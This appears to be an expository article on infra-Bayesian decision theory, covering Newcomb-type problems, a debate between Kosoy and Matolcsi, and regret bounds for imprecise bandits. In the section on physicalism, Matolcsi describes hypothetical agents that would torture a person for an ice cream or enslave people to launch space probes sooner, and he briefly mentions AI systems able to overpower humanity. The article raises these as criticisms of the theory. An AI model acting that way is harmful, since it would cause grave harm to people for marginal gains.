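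An agent that follows *evidential decision theory*, which chooses the action that would be the best news, also takes only the opaque box. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* points out that the infra-Bayesian agent behaves exactly like this agent in Newcomb's problem but not in some others, such as the *counterfactual mugging*. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950. After heads, though, paying would only lose the evidential agent $100, so it refuses.

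The infra-Bayesian agent pays because of the constant in its update rule. After heads, both environments have a scale of ½. The constant is ½ × 10,000 = 5,000 in the environment where Omega predicted payment and 0 in the one where Omega predicted refusal. Paying is worth ½ × (−100) + 5,000 = $4,950 in the first environment and leads to Nirvana in the second, so its worst case is $4,950. Refusing leads to Nirvana in the first environment and is worth $0 in the second, so its worst case is $0.

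The device fails when Omega's prediction concerns a situation that might never arise. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the second one only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw it full. The law includes an environment in which Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both and so leaves the box empty. The agent never sees the box full, so it can't prove Omega wrong and never reaches Nirvana. The worst case is therefore at most $1,000 for every policy, although a real Omega would give $1 million to an agent that would take only the full box.

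In the interview, Kosoy described *pseudocausality*, the condition that excludes this case. It requires that the outcome not depend on what the agent would do in a situation with zero probability. The device does work if Omega bases its decision on what the agent would do if it saw the box empty. An agent that would take only the empty box in that situation would refute the prediction that it would take both, so Omega can't show it an empty box. The agent finds the box full, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000.

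## Objections and replies, 2021 to 2025

### Averaging over the credal set

Anyone used to Bayesian methods will wonder why an agent should keep a whole credal set when it could average the members. AXRP host Daniel Filan asked Kosoy this in the 2021 interview. Kosoy answered that any average makes definite, computable predictions about the part of the world that the set leaves open. For example, if the set specifies only that the even bits of a sequence are all 0, an average still makes such predictions about the odd bits. The agent is then certain again that the whole world is simple enough for it to compute.

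Filan (2022), in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, asked again what an agent would lose by averaging. Kosoy first raised a technicality, that it is unclear what averaging over a credal set means when the set has infinitely many dimensions. The choice of average can change what an agent does. Suppose the left lever of the two-lever machine pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 on each pull, whatever has happened before, and the right lever pays with probability 0.45. Two players can average over this same credal set in different ways. One assumes that the left lever has a single fixed rate, equally likely to be anywhere in the range. The other assumes a fresh random rate for every pull, which amounts to a probability of ½ each time. If the left lever's true rate is 0.42, the fixed-rate player eventually notices and moves to the right lever. The fresh-rate player keeps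 pulling the left lever and loses an average of 3 cents a pull forever, because no run of failures changes its forecast for the next pull.

Kosoy's main answer in 2022 was that errors about the odd bits can spoil what a Bayesian learns about the even ones. This does happen. Suppose all the bits are independent, and each even bit is 0 with probability 0.9 and each odd bit with probability ⅔. A learner has two hypotheses. Hypothesis A is right about the even bits but treats the odd bits as fair coin flips, while hypothesis B is right about the odd bits but gives each even bit only a 0.8 chance of being 0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution is 0.057 per pair of bits for A and 0.037 for B, so the learner converges on B and its probability that an even bit is 0 settles at 0.8. After 10,000 pairs, the odds on B are almost certainly above a trillion to one.

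The learner fails because of how it paired its guesses about the odd and even bits. If every hypothesis treated the odd bits as fair coin flips, those bits would multiply every hypothesis's likelihood by the same factor, and the learner would get the even bits right whatever the odd bits did. Filan's example was a prior that treats the odd bits as fair when only a third of them are 1s. That prior fails absolute continuity, but it does not harm forecasts of the even bits as long as all the hypotheses share the assumption. For patterns without exceptions, the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues shows that a universal mixture learns the even bits even without this shared assumption. Kosoy's claim is therefore too strong as a general statement about Bayesian learning, but it holds for most learners, because they have a limited set of hypotheses that nobody has divided neatly into a part to forecast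 and a part to ignore.

The bet with Omega, who asks whichever question the bettor will get wrong, supports a similar conclusion. Suppose a Bayesian assigns a weight of 1/1000 to the hypothesis that any reply wins only a quarter of the time, and the rest to the hypothesis that any reply wins half the time. Each lost bet multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each win halves them. Once that hypothesis has a weight of about 9.5%, betting no longer looks profitable. Reaching that weight takes about 37 rounds on average and costs about $18. An infra-Bayesian who assigned a weight of only 1/1000 to the law that leaves Omega's choice open would also bet in the first round.

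A Bayesian can learn to decline, but only if one of its hypotheses fits the way Omega cheats. If Omega let the same bettor win 40% of the rounds, the results would fit the harmless hypothesis better than the gloomy one. There would be about a two-in-three chance that the bettor kept playing forever, losing an average of 16 cents a round. A bettor with hypotheses for more win rates would learn to decline in this case too. The law needs no such additions, because it covers every way of choosing the question. This is a real advantage, though the slogan that Bayesians are certain to lose money overstates it.

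### How coarse a useful law can be

An early reader of Appel and Kosoy's sequence objected that non-realizability is still a problem with sets of distributions, because if the truth lies outside all of the agent's laws, the agent doesn't know its worst case either.

Any class that includes the law permitting everything trivially contains a true law, because that law is true of every environment. But it guarantees only that the outcome will be no worse than the worst possible one. The important question is whether a law can be coarse enough for a limited agent to use and still detailed enough to help.

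Kosoy's argument that an infra-Bayesian agent can have a workable prior begins with the usual defence of Solomonoff's prior, that the universe is simple. The universal mixture is uncomputable, so a simple universe can't contain an agent that uses it. The universe might contain an agent that mixes only the programs it has the resources to run, but that agent's prior is right only if the universe is also easy to compute, which it isn't. An infra-Bayesian version of the same agent needs only some properties of the universe to be simple, easy to compute and useful to exploit. In a later exchange, Kosoy described building such a prior by starting with a simplicity prior over exact hypotheses that nobody could compute, then replacing each hypothesis with a manageable law that includes it.

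This argument is partly persuasive, because including a rough truth is much easier than including an exact one, and physics, engineering and ordinary life are full of rough truths. But it doesn't show that rough truths are enough to make an agent behave well, and Matolcsi's 2023 examples suggest that they often aren't.

Matolcsi's bandit learner has a planted fault that makes it play the costly action Y for as long as the observations alternate. When observations cost nothing, the law that permits everything rules out this fault. The result changes if each 1 the agent sees costs $10, while Y still costs $1 more than X and neither action affects the observations. The agent's laws each give a range for the probability of a 1 in every round. If the top of the range is at most 0.99, the alternating pattern soon breaks, and the fault costs at most about $200 in total. If the top is above 0.99,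 the worst case is an almost unbroken run of 1s, which costs nearly $10 a round. Alternation averages only $6 a round even with the fault, so it is never the worst case. The faulty policy therefore has vanishing regret under every law in the class, even though it wastes $1 a round forever in a world that alternates.

A better law fixes this, and Matolcsi worked out how much better it has to be for the square-free sequence. That sequence has 0s only at multiples of squares such as 4 and 9, so about 60.8% of its bits are 1s. Under a law that sets every fourth bit and every ninth bit to 0 and leaves the rest unconstrained, at most two-thirds of the bits are 1s, so always playing X costs at most $6.67 a round. A policy that plays Y throughout the true sequence pays $6.08 a round for the 1s and $1 for Y, a total of $7.08. The law permits the true sequence, so this policy's worst case is worse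 than $6.67, and any policy with low regret against the law must avoid the fault.

A law needs more detail to forbid cheaper mistakes. By the same arithmetic, a law that mentions only every fourth bit allows a worst case of $7.50 a round, so it doesn't forbid the fault. If Y cost 10 cents more than X instead of $1, the law would need a rule for the square of each of the first seven primes, up to 289, and not just for 4 and 9. In general, a law forbids a mistake only when the mistake costs more than the gap between the law's worst case and what actually happens.

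Matolcsi illustrated the general worry with a hot stove. An agent has learned that touching the stove always burns, and has no useful laws about anything else. As long as the rest of its life goes badly, it must avoid the stove to get what it is guaranteed. Suppose the rain then stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, and together these are worth more to it than avoiding a burn. The agent is now doing better than its worst case, so it could touch the stove and still receive everything the law guaranteed. A regret bound limits total regret, so an agent with unexplained good luck may waste the surplus on mistakes it has already learned to recognise.

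An obvious repair is to add laws, for many values of c, under which the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove is at most c, but Matolcsi argued that no version of this works in general. A law about a fixed period, such as "at least 35 good observations in every 100 rounds", fails in a world where the good and bad runs keep getting longer. A law about the agent's whole life has to refer to how long that life is, and such laws can make learning impossible. For example, under one such law the stove burns the agent for the first half of its life and then turns things to gold. Testing this law takes half a lifetime of being burned, which is wasted if the law is false, but an agent that skips the test misses the gold if the law is true.

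Kosoy conceded that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but replied that natural learning algorithms wouldn't do it. An algorithm that always acts on some hypothesis that the evidence still supports has no reason to touch the stove unless touching it helps under one of those hypotheses. Kosoy also looked for a formal standard, stricter than low regret, that would forbid the behaviour, but a very small example shows the difficulty. A bad sign carries a loss of 1, a good sign carries no loss, and action b adds 0.1 more loss than action a. Under the law that permits everything, taking b only after good signs is as good as never taking it, because in the worst case no good sign ever appears. But under some more detailed laws, b is the right choice after a good sign, because it leads to the next good sign. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior never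 finishes learning that the stove only burns, and has to keep testing it now and then.

That reply answers the accusation of stupidity better than the complaint about guarantees. Somebody would have to plant the faults, as in the Bayesian examples, and a sensible algorithm wouldn't have them. But a Bayesian can say the same about sensible Bayesian algorithms, and infra-Bayesianism was supposed to give proofs where Bayesians had only expectations. Matolcsi judged that the provable guarantees for general environments were weak, although better than the classical ones, and suspected that laws detailed enough to prevent all such mistakes would be too detailed for any real agent. Nobody has described a class of laws that is small enough to learn and good enough for an environment as rich as the real one.

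### Whether worst-case planning is too cautious

The same early reader also objected that in the worst case a person has a stroke in the next few seconds and dies, and nobody should choose plans by how well they do in that case.

Kosoy replied that the agent has a prior over many laws, one of which can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and that an agent that learns this law plans accordingly. On this account, an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what is both unknown and unknowable. Kosoy compared this to logic, in that an agent that assumes the worst situation consistent with what it has learned gains only what it can prove it will gain. Even before the agent learns anything, a stroke that no plan could prevent doesn't affect its choice between plans.

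Another commenter worried that an agent that always assumes the worst would do terrible things, since anything would be better than what it otherwise expected. Matolcsi, although critical of the theory, defended it on this point. He argued that when the agent sees, for instance, that a chair in the room is not broken, it learns that something keeps chairs intact, so it has no reason to think that breaking the chair would be an improvement.

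The replies work when the agent has enough laws. Suppose the maximin player at the two-lever machine, who never tries the left lever because it might pay at only 0.4, also considers ten narrower laws, from 0.40–0.42 up to 0.58–0.60. The player can then test the left lever and find out which of them holds. If the lever pays at 0.6 throughout, the player eventually earns $0.60 a pull instead of $0.45. The test uses up pulls, and a larger collection of laws takes longer to sort through. An infra-Bayesian agent's caution therefore depends much more on its laws and their weights than on the maximin rule.

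Infra-Bayesian agents still lose some performance in worlds where nothing is working against them, and simulations in 2026 measured this loss. One commenter argued that training in such worlds would favour agents that reason like ordinary Bayesians. Matolcsi replied that no real system can be a full Bayesian, because none has hypotheses that describe the whole world. Matolcsi thought that no real system can be a full infra-Bayesian either, because its laws would need too much detail. The comparison is therefore between two idealisations, and Matolcsi granted that infra-Bayesianism is needlessly paranoid in some respects.

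This kind of caution also doesn't guarantee that an agent avoids traps. Suppose a machine has three levers. The middle one always pays 10 cents. One of the outer levers pays $1 every time and the other jams the machine for good, but the player doesn't know which is which. If the player puts both possibilities into a single law, each outer lever is worth nothing in the worst case, so it pulls the middle one forever. If it gives each possibility its own law with a weight of ½, each outer lever is worth an average of 50 cents a pull, so it tries one and has a 50% chance of jamming the machine. Both descriptions are legitimate, and the theory doesn't determine which one to use.

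In an exchange with a researcher who had designed a pessimistic agent to avoid traps, Kosoy pointed out that the researcher's proofs assume realizability, while infra-Bayesianism drops realizability and sets traps aside. The researcher agreed that the two approaches use similar mathematical objects to prove very different things, and Kosoy thought the two might be merged. Matolcsi considered traps the most serious shortcoming of the standard models because the real world is full of them, especially death.

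### What the theory had delivered by 2023

Matolcsi's broadest criticism was that infra-Bayesianism had produced many definitions and conjectures but very few results of the form "this holds for infra-Bayesian agents, and we can't prove it for AIXI". The most convincing exceptions involved problems with predictors, such as Newcomb's. Results on games between infra-Bayesian agents were only preliminary. In 2021, Kosoy expected to be able to prove that such agents would at least learn to avoid strategies that no reasonable belief about the opponent could justify, but had not yet proved it.

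Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already studied an update rule equivalent to the infra-Bayesian one, and had described it in terms of preferences between plans. Kosoy and Appel contributed a new mathematical form for the rule, the connection to regret and reinforcement learning, and the treatment of predictors.

Matolcsi didn't blame Kosoy for the shortage, since essentially two people had worked on hard problems for a few years. Matolcsi still advised newcomers to try the problems on their own first, because nothing yet showed that the framework was especially promising. Matolcsi expected Kosoy to agree that strong evidence was missing but still consider the framework the best approach available.

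Matolcsi raised a separate doubt about whether ideal agents are worth studying at all. Matolcsi used chess to argue that they are. Nobody can easily predict a strong player's reply to a crude opening attack by inspecting the player's brain, or a chess program's neural network. But one can prove that perfect play doesn't lose to the attack, and expect a strong player to be close enough to perfect not to lose to it either. Matolcsi then questioned this argument by asking whether a better mathematical theory of ideal agents would have helped British generals predict Napoleon, or helped Napoleon's teachers raise a more peaceful man. Matolcsi expected the first AI systems capable of overpowering humanity to be more like Napoleon than like perfect chess players.

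Chess is a favourable case because the ideal is easy to state and the players come close to it. Whether future AI systems will come close to any ideal is an empirical question, and neither Matolcsi nor Kosoy had evidence that settled it. As Matolcsi understood it, Kosoy hoped partly that people would deliberately build systems on principles they understand, which would make the theory relevant to those systems.

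### Agents that cannot treat any event as bad

The objection that Kosoy takes most seriously concerns *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, an extension of the theory to agents that are part of the world they describe, which Kosoy and Appel published in late 2021. An ordinary learning agent's hypotheses are about its own observations, and Kosoy illustrated the problem with this by imagining a towel thrown over an AI's camera. "Every pixel is black" is a very simple event in the camera's data, so the agent may take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever it happens. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis because a covered camera has no special role in physics.

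A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe as a whole. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in each hypothetical universe where that code is running. It expects to observe the inputs the code receives there. Its goals also concern the universe rather than its own observations, and Kosoy and Appel define them in terms of which computations the universe runs and what they output. An agent that cares about other people, for example, wants the universe to run the computations that make up those people's happy lives.

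These definitions lead to the *monotonicity principle*, under which a physicalist agent can never prefer that a program not run. Any description of the universe might be a rough version of a more detailed one. A description in terms of quantum fields, for example, might leave out something smaller that is running further programs. The agent can therefore be certain that a program is running but never that one isn't. If it wanted some program not to run, the worst case under every plan would be that the program was running anyway, so the preference could not affect any choice.

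Matolcsi pointed out that this is disastrous for human values. Such an agent would agree to create a person and torture them for a hundred years in return for an ice cream, because it gives the ice cream some value and the torture none.

Matolcsi also argued that the principle doesn't depend on physicalism. Suppose an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent cares about the whole universe, and its laws don't constrain the parts it hasn't observed. Suppose also that the badness of identical copies of an experience grows more slowly than their number, say as the logarithm. This has some appeal, since a computer that runs every step of a simulation twice to check for errors doesn't seem to create twice the suffering. In the worst case, the unobserved parts already contain an enormous number of copies of the tortured person. If there are a trillion, one more adds only about a trillionth of a unit of badness.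 The worst case contains no copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, so that enjoyment counts at full value. An ordinary Bayesian would have no reason to expect more hidden torture than hidden ice cream, and would refuse the trade.

Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything at all to be running somewhere. Physicalism assumes this because the assumption gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent moves to a more detailed description. Kosoy conjectures that these properties matter for learning, but doesn't know whether they are necessary. Kosoy has also suggested that the principle might be tolerable in practice, because resources are finite and an agent that spends them on misery gives up the happiness it could have created instead. Kosoy stressed that nobody is proposing to build such an agent now, and that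 the aim is to study the assumptions until people can be confident about them.

The argument from finite resources is the weakest of these. Finite resources make suffering wasteful, but the agent would still cause it whenever that was an efficient way to get something else. Matolcsi's example was an agent that enslaves everyone on Earth to launch its space probes slightly sooner, because the extra territory would hold more happy lives than would be lost in the labour camps. In a review of the work about a year after its publication, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework, and admitted that every solution so far required accepting something philosophically strange.

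The reply about unlimited Knightian uncertainty is better. Matolcsi's general argument needs both the unconstrained unseen universe and the discount for copies. An agent can treat torture as bad if its laws limit how much hidden suffering there can be, if it counts every copy in full, or if its rewards depend only on its own actions and observations, which is the setting for the regret guarantees. The principle is a serious problem for the physicalist extension and for any infra-Bayesian agent with goals about the whole universe. It also shows that a credal set with no constraints is not a neutral expression of ignorance, because under maximin the agent evaluates each action by the worst case the set allows.

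### Learning without simulating

The last exchange, from 2025, concerns the premise that an agent can't have an exact hypothesis about a world more complex than itself. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents this as a limit on what an agent can specify. A reader gave two counterexamples to that wording, the functions for the largest clique and the largest independent set in a graph, each of which takes only one line to write down. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the hypothesis class as a whole, not on how hard each hypothesis is to compute.

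Kosoy agreed that this was true but called it "mostly immaterial", because a class that people could write down and a learner could learn would still be very unlikely to describe the real universe exactly. People need learning algorithms because they don't know much of what they want the agent to know, and writing in the rest by hand would take too much work. The class must therefore be very broad and mostly uninformative, unlike a class with two carefully chosen members.

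The example also depends on the learner being free to choose its question. It can ask about a fully joined graph, on which both functions are trivial to evaluate. If nature instead supplies graphs of a million dots each, and a coin flip decides whether each pair is joined, the largest joined group and the largest unjoined group will each have about 33 dots. A simple greedy search finds groups of only about 20. A learner that receives the answer 33 can't easily tell which function produced it.

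Like the learner who can choose its experiments, scientists often test exact laws where the predictions are easy to calculate, and they can become confident in laws they could never use to simulate the whole world. So the reader is right that a learner can identify the rules behind its environment without being able to simulate it. But an agent that wants to choose the action with the highest expected reward has to work out what each action leads to, and an exact hypothesis it can't evaluate is of little use for that. A weather forecaster who knows the equations of fluid flow exactly still has to plan with approximations.

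## Regret bounds for worst-case planners, 2024 to 2025

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a 2024 master's thesis that also appeared as a journal article in 2025, Kosoy began to answer which classes of laws are learnable and how long learning them takes. The theorem that an infra-Bayesian agent learns every learnable class leaves both questions open.

In an imprecise bandit, each arm has a fixed credal set of distributions over outcomes, and the learner doesn't know these sets. In every round the learner picks an arm, and nature then picks any distribution from that arm's set, possibly based on the whole history and the arm just picked. The learner starts with a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every arm. These hypotheses are a simple kind of law, in which past rounds never change which distributions nature can choose for an arm.

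### A weaker benchmark

As with other laws, regret is measured against the best guarantee, which here comes from a single arm. Suppose the right lever pays $1 half the time, and the left lever pays $1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8 that can change from pull to pull. The best guarantee is an expected $0.50 a pull, from the right lever. A learner who always pulls right therefore has no regret, even if the left lever pays with probability 0.8 throughout.

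This learner's regret is $0.30 a pull under both of the usual benchmarks. In a *stochastic* bandit, where each lever's odds never change, regret is the gap to the lever with the highest expected payoff. In an *adversarial* bandit, where payoffs can change in any way, regret is the gap to the single lever that would have earned the most over all the rounds. The adversarial benchmark is at least as hard to meet as the worst-case one, because the lever with the best guarantee is one of the fixed levers being compared. Known algorithms have regret of order √(KN) against the best of K fixed levers over N rounds, so a machine with few levers doesn't need a new theory.

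Those algorithms don't help when there are infinitely many arms, such as all possible doses of a drug. Adversarial theory then requires each round's reward to vary regularly with the arm, for example linearly. Kosoy assumes only that the credal sets vary regularly with the arm, and within those sets nature's response to tiny changes of arm can be arbitrarily abrupt. This weaker assumption comes with the weaker benchmark.

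### Traffic lights

The thesis illustrates this with a program that sets a city's traffic lights every day. In the simplest version, one road runs from a residential neighbourhood to the beach, another from the neighbourhood to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The program chooses how long each light stays red and green at the two crossings, then counts the trips on each road. It tries to minimize drivers' total waiting time.

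The average number of trips on the crossing road is an unknown constant, and so is the average number of leisure trips from the neighbourhood. The split of leisure trips between beach and cinema can change in any way, with the weather, the films or the lights themselves. Residents might all switch destination when one red light gets a second longer, so the waiting time needn't vary smoothly with the light settings.

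Suppose each light lasts between 20 and 60 seconds, and an average day has 800 leisure trips and 50 trips on the crossing road. A driver's average wait at a light is the fraction of time it is red times half the length of the red period.

| Green/red for leisure drivers | Waiting if all go to the beach | Waiting if all go to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s/20 s at both crossings | 4,500 s | 4,500 s |
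| 40 s/20 s at both crossings | 4,000 s | 4,000 s |
| 60 s/20 s on the beach road, 20 s/60 s on the cinema road | 3,250 s | 19,250 s |

The middle setting has the best guarantee, and the program has to learn the two averages to find it. If the crossing road had 400 trips a day instead of 50, the middle setting would cause about 13,300 seconds of delay, and 20-second lights everywhere would have the best guarantee, at 8,000. But the program never needs to learn how the leisure trips divide. If residents always went to the beach, the last setting would save 750 seconds a day, yet the program could never use it and still have no regret by this measure. If residents reacted to that setting by going to the cinema, it would cause 15,250 seconds more delay than the middle one.

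### How IUCB learns

Kosoy's algorithm, *imprecise UCB* (IUCB), adapts the standard bandit method of playing the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. It keeps a set of hypotheses that the data haven't ruled out. At the start of each cycle, it finds the hypothesis in this set with the highest guarantee, then repeatedly plays the arm that achieves that guarantee. After each round, it averages the cycle's outcomes so far and measures how far each remaining hypothesis is from allowing that average.

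Random noise in an average of τ outcomes shrinks in proportion to 1/√τ, and so do IUCB's thresholds. A cycle ends when some hypothesis is further from the data than 2(D + 1)η/√τ, where D is the dimension of the hypothesis space and η is a safety margin. IUCB then discards every hypothesis further from the data than η/√τ and starts a new cycle.

The averages are informative even though nature can choose a different distribution every day. Each day's expected outcome satisfies the true hypothesis's equations, and because these equations are linear, so does the average of these expected outcomes over many days. The split between beach and cinema may vary widely from day to day, but the average number of leisure trips still approaches 800.

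IUCB is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what nature will do under it. In the traffic example, it begins with the hypothesis that nobody drives, which the first few counts refute. In general, the chosen hypothesis guarantees at least as much reward as the true one, as long as the true one is still in the set. If the outcomes fit the chosen hypothesis, the learner gets at least that much reward and has no regret. If the rewards fall clearly short, the outcomes conflict with the hypothesis, and IUCB can soon discard it. This can happen only a limited number of times before all the remaining hypotheses agree closely about the arms that matter.

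### The rates and what they depend on

Kosoy proved that IUCB's expected regret over N rounds is at most of order

(R/S) × D² × W^(5/6) × √N,

ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that barely grows with N. Here W is the number of independent equations in each hypothesis, and R and S describe the geometry of the problem. The number of arms doesn't appear. Regret per round shrinks like 1/√N, so a learner with four times as many rounds has about half the average regret. No algorithm can beat √N in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already have this limit.

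The bound becomes logarithmic in N if the hypothesis class has a positive *gap* g. A false hypothesis is misleading if its optimal reward guarantee is at least as high as the true hypothesis's, but the arm it identifies as optimal has a worse guarantee under the true hypothesis. A positive gap means that, for every misleading hypothesis, its set of expected outcomes for that arm is at least g away from the true hypothesis's set. A fixed number of rounds is then enough to detect any misleading hypothesis. Between a thousand rounds and a million, √N grows by a factor of about 32, while ln N only doubles.

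The logarithmic rate also applies to some repeated games in which the learner doesn't know the payoffs, where adversarial algorithms guarantee only √N regret. But for two-player games, the coefficient grows as the 17/3 power of the number of pairs of moves, so doubling the number of pairs multiplies the bound by about 50.

The number S measures the angle at which a hypothesis cuts the boundary of the space of possible outcomes. Suppose expected outcomes lie in a disc of radius 1, and the hypothesis is that they lie on a certain line. A line 0.6 from the centre crosses the disc's edge at two points, each 0.8 from the midpoint between them. Moving the line outwards by 0.01 shifts each crossing point along the line by about 0.008. If the line is 0.98 from the centre, the same move shifts each point by about 0.06. The worst case is often at the edge, so when the line is nearly tangent, a small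 error about the hypothesis causes a large error about what it guarantees. S is at least 0.8 for the first line and at least 0.2 for the second.

R measures how unevenly changes in a hypothesis affect the outcomes it allows. For hypotheses that consist of one equation, under mild conditions, R need not exceed the ratio of the strongest to the weakest effect such a change can have. Neither R nor S has a counterpart in the theory of ordinary linear bandits, but Kosoy proved that regret must depend on both to some extent. In one family of problems with R of order N^(3/2), every learner's regret is proportional to N, so its average regret per round does not shrink as N grows.

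S and R are both small in one important case, in which a hypothesis fixes some conditional probabilities and leaves others open. The thesis describes a doctor who adjusts a patient's medication every month. The chance of symptom A, and the chance of symptom C given A and B, depend on the doses through known formulas with unknown constants for each patient. Symptom B is too poorly understood to predict. In this example S is 1 and R is at most 12, so the doctor can learn how A and C respond to the doses while treating B as if an adversary chose it.

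The theorem applies only to hypotheses stated as equations, such as "leisure trips average 800 a day", and not to inequalities, such as "leisure trips average at least 800 a day". For one family of inequalities in D dimensions, Kosoy's lower bound implies that no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than about N^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is N^0.9 when D is 21. The range of probabilities for the left lever is also an inequality, so the theorem doesn't cover such examples, although the adversarial algorithms can handle them when there are only two levers.

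### A general measure of difficulty

Linear equations can describe only some of the laws an agent might need. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) instead allows arbitrary classes of models, each of which assigns a convex set of distributions to every decision. A decision can be a single arm or a complete policy for a multi-step episode, so the framework also covers some reinforcement learning. For example, a household robot could learn fairly exact probabilities for how objects move but only a set of probabilities for how people behave.

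The theory builds on the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary models. Suppose an agent believes that both levers of a machine pay half the time. Depending on how often the agent plans to pull each lever, some other models are hard to distinguish from this belief. The coefficient is the agent's regret under the worst of these models when it chooses the plan that makes this regret smallest.

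With the two levers, the best plan is to pull each equally often. If the agent treats every model within an average Hellinger distance (a standard measure of how different two distributions are) of ε = 0.05 as a near-mimic, the worst of these models has one lever paying 57% of the time and the other 43%. Under that model, the agent would earn 7 cents less per pull than it could, so the coefficient is about 0.07, and it shrinks in proportion to ε. A small coefficient means the agent either earns nearly as much as it could or gets data that will correct its belief.

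Appel and Kosoy changed the definition in three ways to suit credal sets. Distance is now measured only from the belief to the model. A model under which the left lever pays between 0.4 and 0.6 is a perfect mimic of the belief that it pays 0.5, because nature could choose 0.5 every time. Regret is now the model's best guarantee minus the reward the agent expects under its belief. If the right lever pays 0.45 under this model, the best guarantee is $0.45, less than the $0.50 the agent expects, so the model creates no regret. Finally, the cutoff for near-mimics is gradual, so a model whose squared distance is twice the limit still counts at half weight.

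The coefficient separates learnable problems, where some algorithm's regret grows no faster than N raised to some power below 1, from unlearnable ones. A problem is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent can estimate well enough, and unlearnable if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The exact rates are less certain. When the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the upper bound on regret is of order N^(3/4) and the lower bound only about N^(1/2).

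### Beliefs from a betting market

To use the coefficient, an agent must form beliefs from its history. Appel and Kosoy's estimator does this with a prediction market much like Kosoy's 2017 forecaster, and both draw on the *logical induction* of Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. Each model has its own bettor, and again no bettor can keep winning, so the forecasts must move close to the credal set of every true model.

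A forecast can be consistent with a true model and still mislead the agent. Suppose that under the model, an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, and the true average is 0.8. A market that always forecasts 0.9 is consistent with the model, but the agent may keep choosing the arm because it overestimates the reward. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates the rewards.

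For a finite class of K models, the total squared error is at most ln(2K/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 12, however many rounds there are. A Bayesian learner in the realizable case has nearly the same bound, so replacing distributions with credal sets barely loosens it.

The method improved the best known bounds for two kinds of problem. In the table, N is the number of rounds or episodes, H the number of steps per episode, M the number of states and A the number of actions. Both columns omit logarithmic factors.

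| Problem | Earlier bound | Appel and Kosoy's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Robust linear bandits | D² × (1/S + 1) × R × √(WN) | D × (1/S + 1) × R × √(WN) |
| Tabular robust reinforcement learning | H² × (MA)^(1/3) × N^(2/3) | H × √(M³AN) |

The earlier bound for linear bandits is from Kosoy's thesis, and the new one grows in proportion to the dimension D, as in the classical theory. Tabular reinforcement learning treats every state separately, with no formula connecting them, and in the robust version nature chooses each next state and reward from a credal set. The earlier bound for this setting, from a 2021 paper by Yi Tian and colleagues on learning in games, has an extra factor of H because the rewards in an episode could total as much as H, whereas Appel and Kosoy essentially limit the total to 1.

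After that adjustment, and ignoring constants, the new bound for tabular learning is smaller only when N exceeds M⁷ × A. With 10 states and 5 actions, that means more than 50 million episodes. The new bound is therefore an improvement only over long runs on problems with few states.

The proof for tabular learning also shows that a model can be useful while specifying very little. Appel and Kosoy replace each full model with a list of much weaker claims, one for each state and step. Each claim is that a particular action's immediate reward plus the value of the next state is at least some number on average, with no prediction about other actions. If the full model is true, so are these claims, and a learner with low regret against the claims also has low regret against the full model.

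Like the thesis, this work assumes that at least one model in the class is true. If several are, the learner does about as well as the highest of their guarantees. The bounds don't apply when no model in the class is true. Suppose the average number of leisure trips in the traffic example fell from 800 to 500 when the holidays ended. No hypothesis with a fixed average would then be true, and IUCB might discard every hypothesis it had. A designer could guard against this with a wider class, but the guarantees would get weaker or the learning slower.

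### Predicting with sets of answers

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies forecasting without rewards, which gives a clearer view of what a learner can find out about a set of possibilities. The learner answers each question with a set of labels. For example, it might predict a car's next position from the laws of physics without assuming anything about the driver, in which case the true hypothesis gives the set of positions the car could reach. An answer is overconfident if it leaves out what actually happens, underconfident if it includes something the true hypothesis forbids, and correct otherwise.

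Kosoy proved that for any hypothesis class with finitely many labels, the number of mistakes a learner must make over N rounds in the worst case stays below a constant, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N. In ordinary online learning, where every question has one right answer, only the first and last cases occur.

The √N pattern arises because underconfidence is hard to detect. Suppose exactly one street in a large city is always clear, and every other street may be clear or jammed on any given day. In each round, the learner is given a street and answers "clear" or "either". Answering "either" for the always-clear street is a mistake, but the learner never sees evidence of it. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner can answer "either" for each street until it has seen that street clear 100 times in a row, and then answer "clear" unless the street is ever jammed. It makes at most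 100 underconfident mistakes, all on the always-clear street. Each overconfident mistake takes more than 100 rounds, so there are fewer than 100 of those. The total is below 200, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

The same three patterns occur in *apple tasting*, an older problem in which a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Kosoy showed that every apple-tasting problem has an ambiguous version with the same worst-case number of mistakes. This theory also assumes that some hypothesis in the class is true, and early attempts to drop the assumption suggested that the classical methods don't carry over.

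### Whether a computer can run these learners

Neither the thesis nor the 2025 conference paper addresses how much computation the learners need. IUCB, for instance, must search all the remaining hypotheses for the one with the best guarantee. The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) have been run, but only on finite problems.

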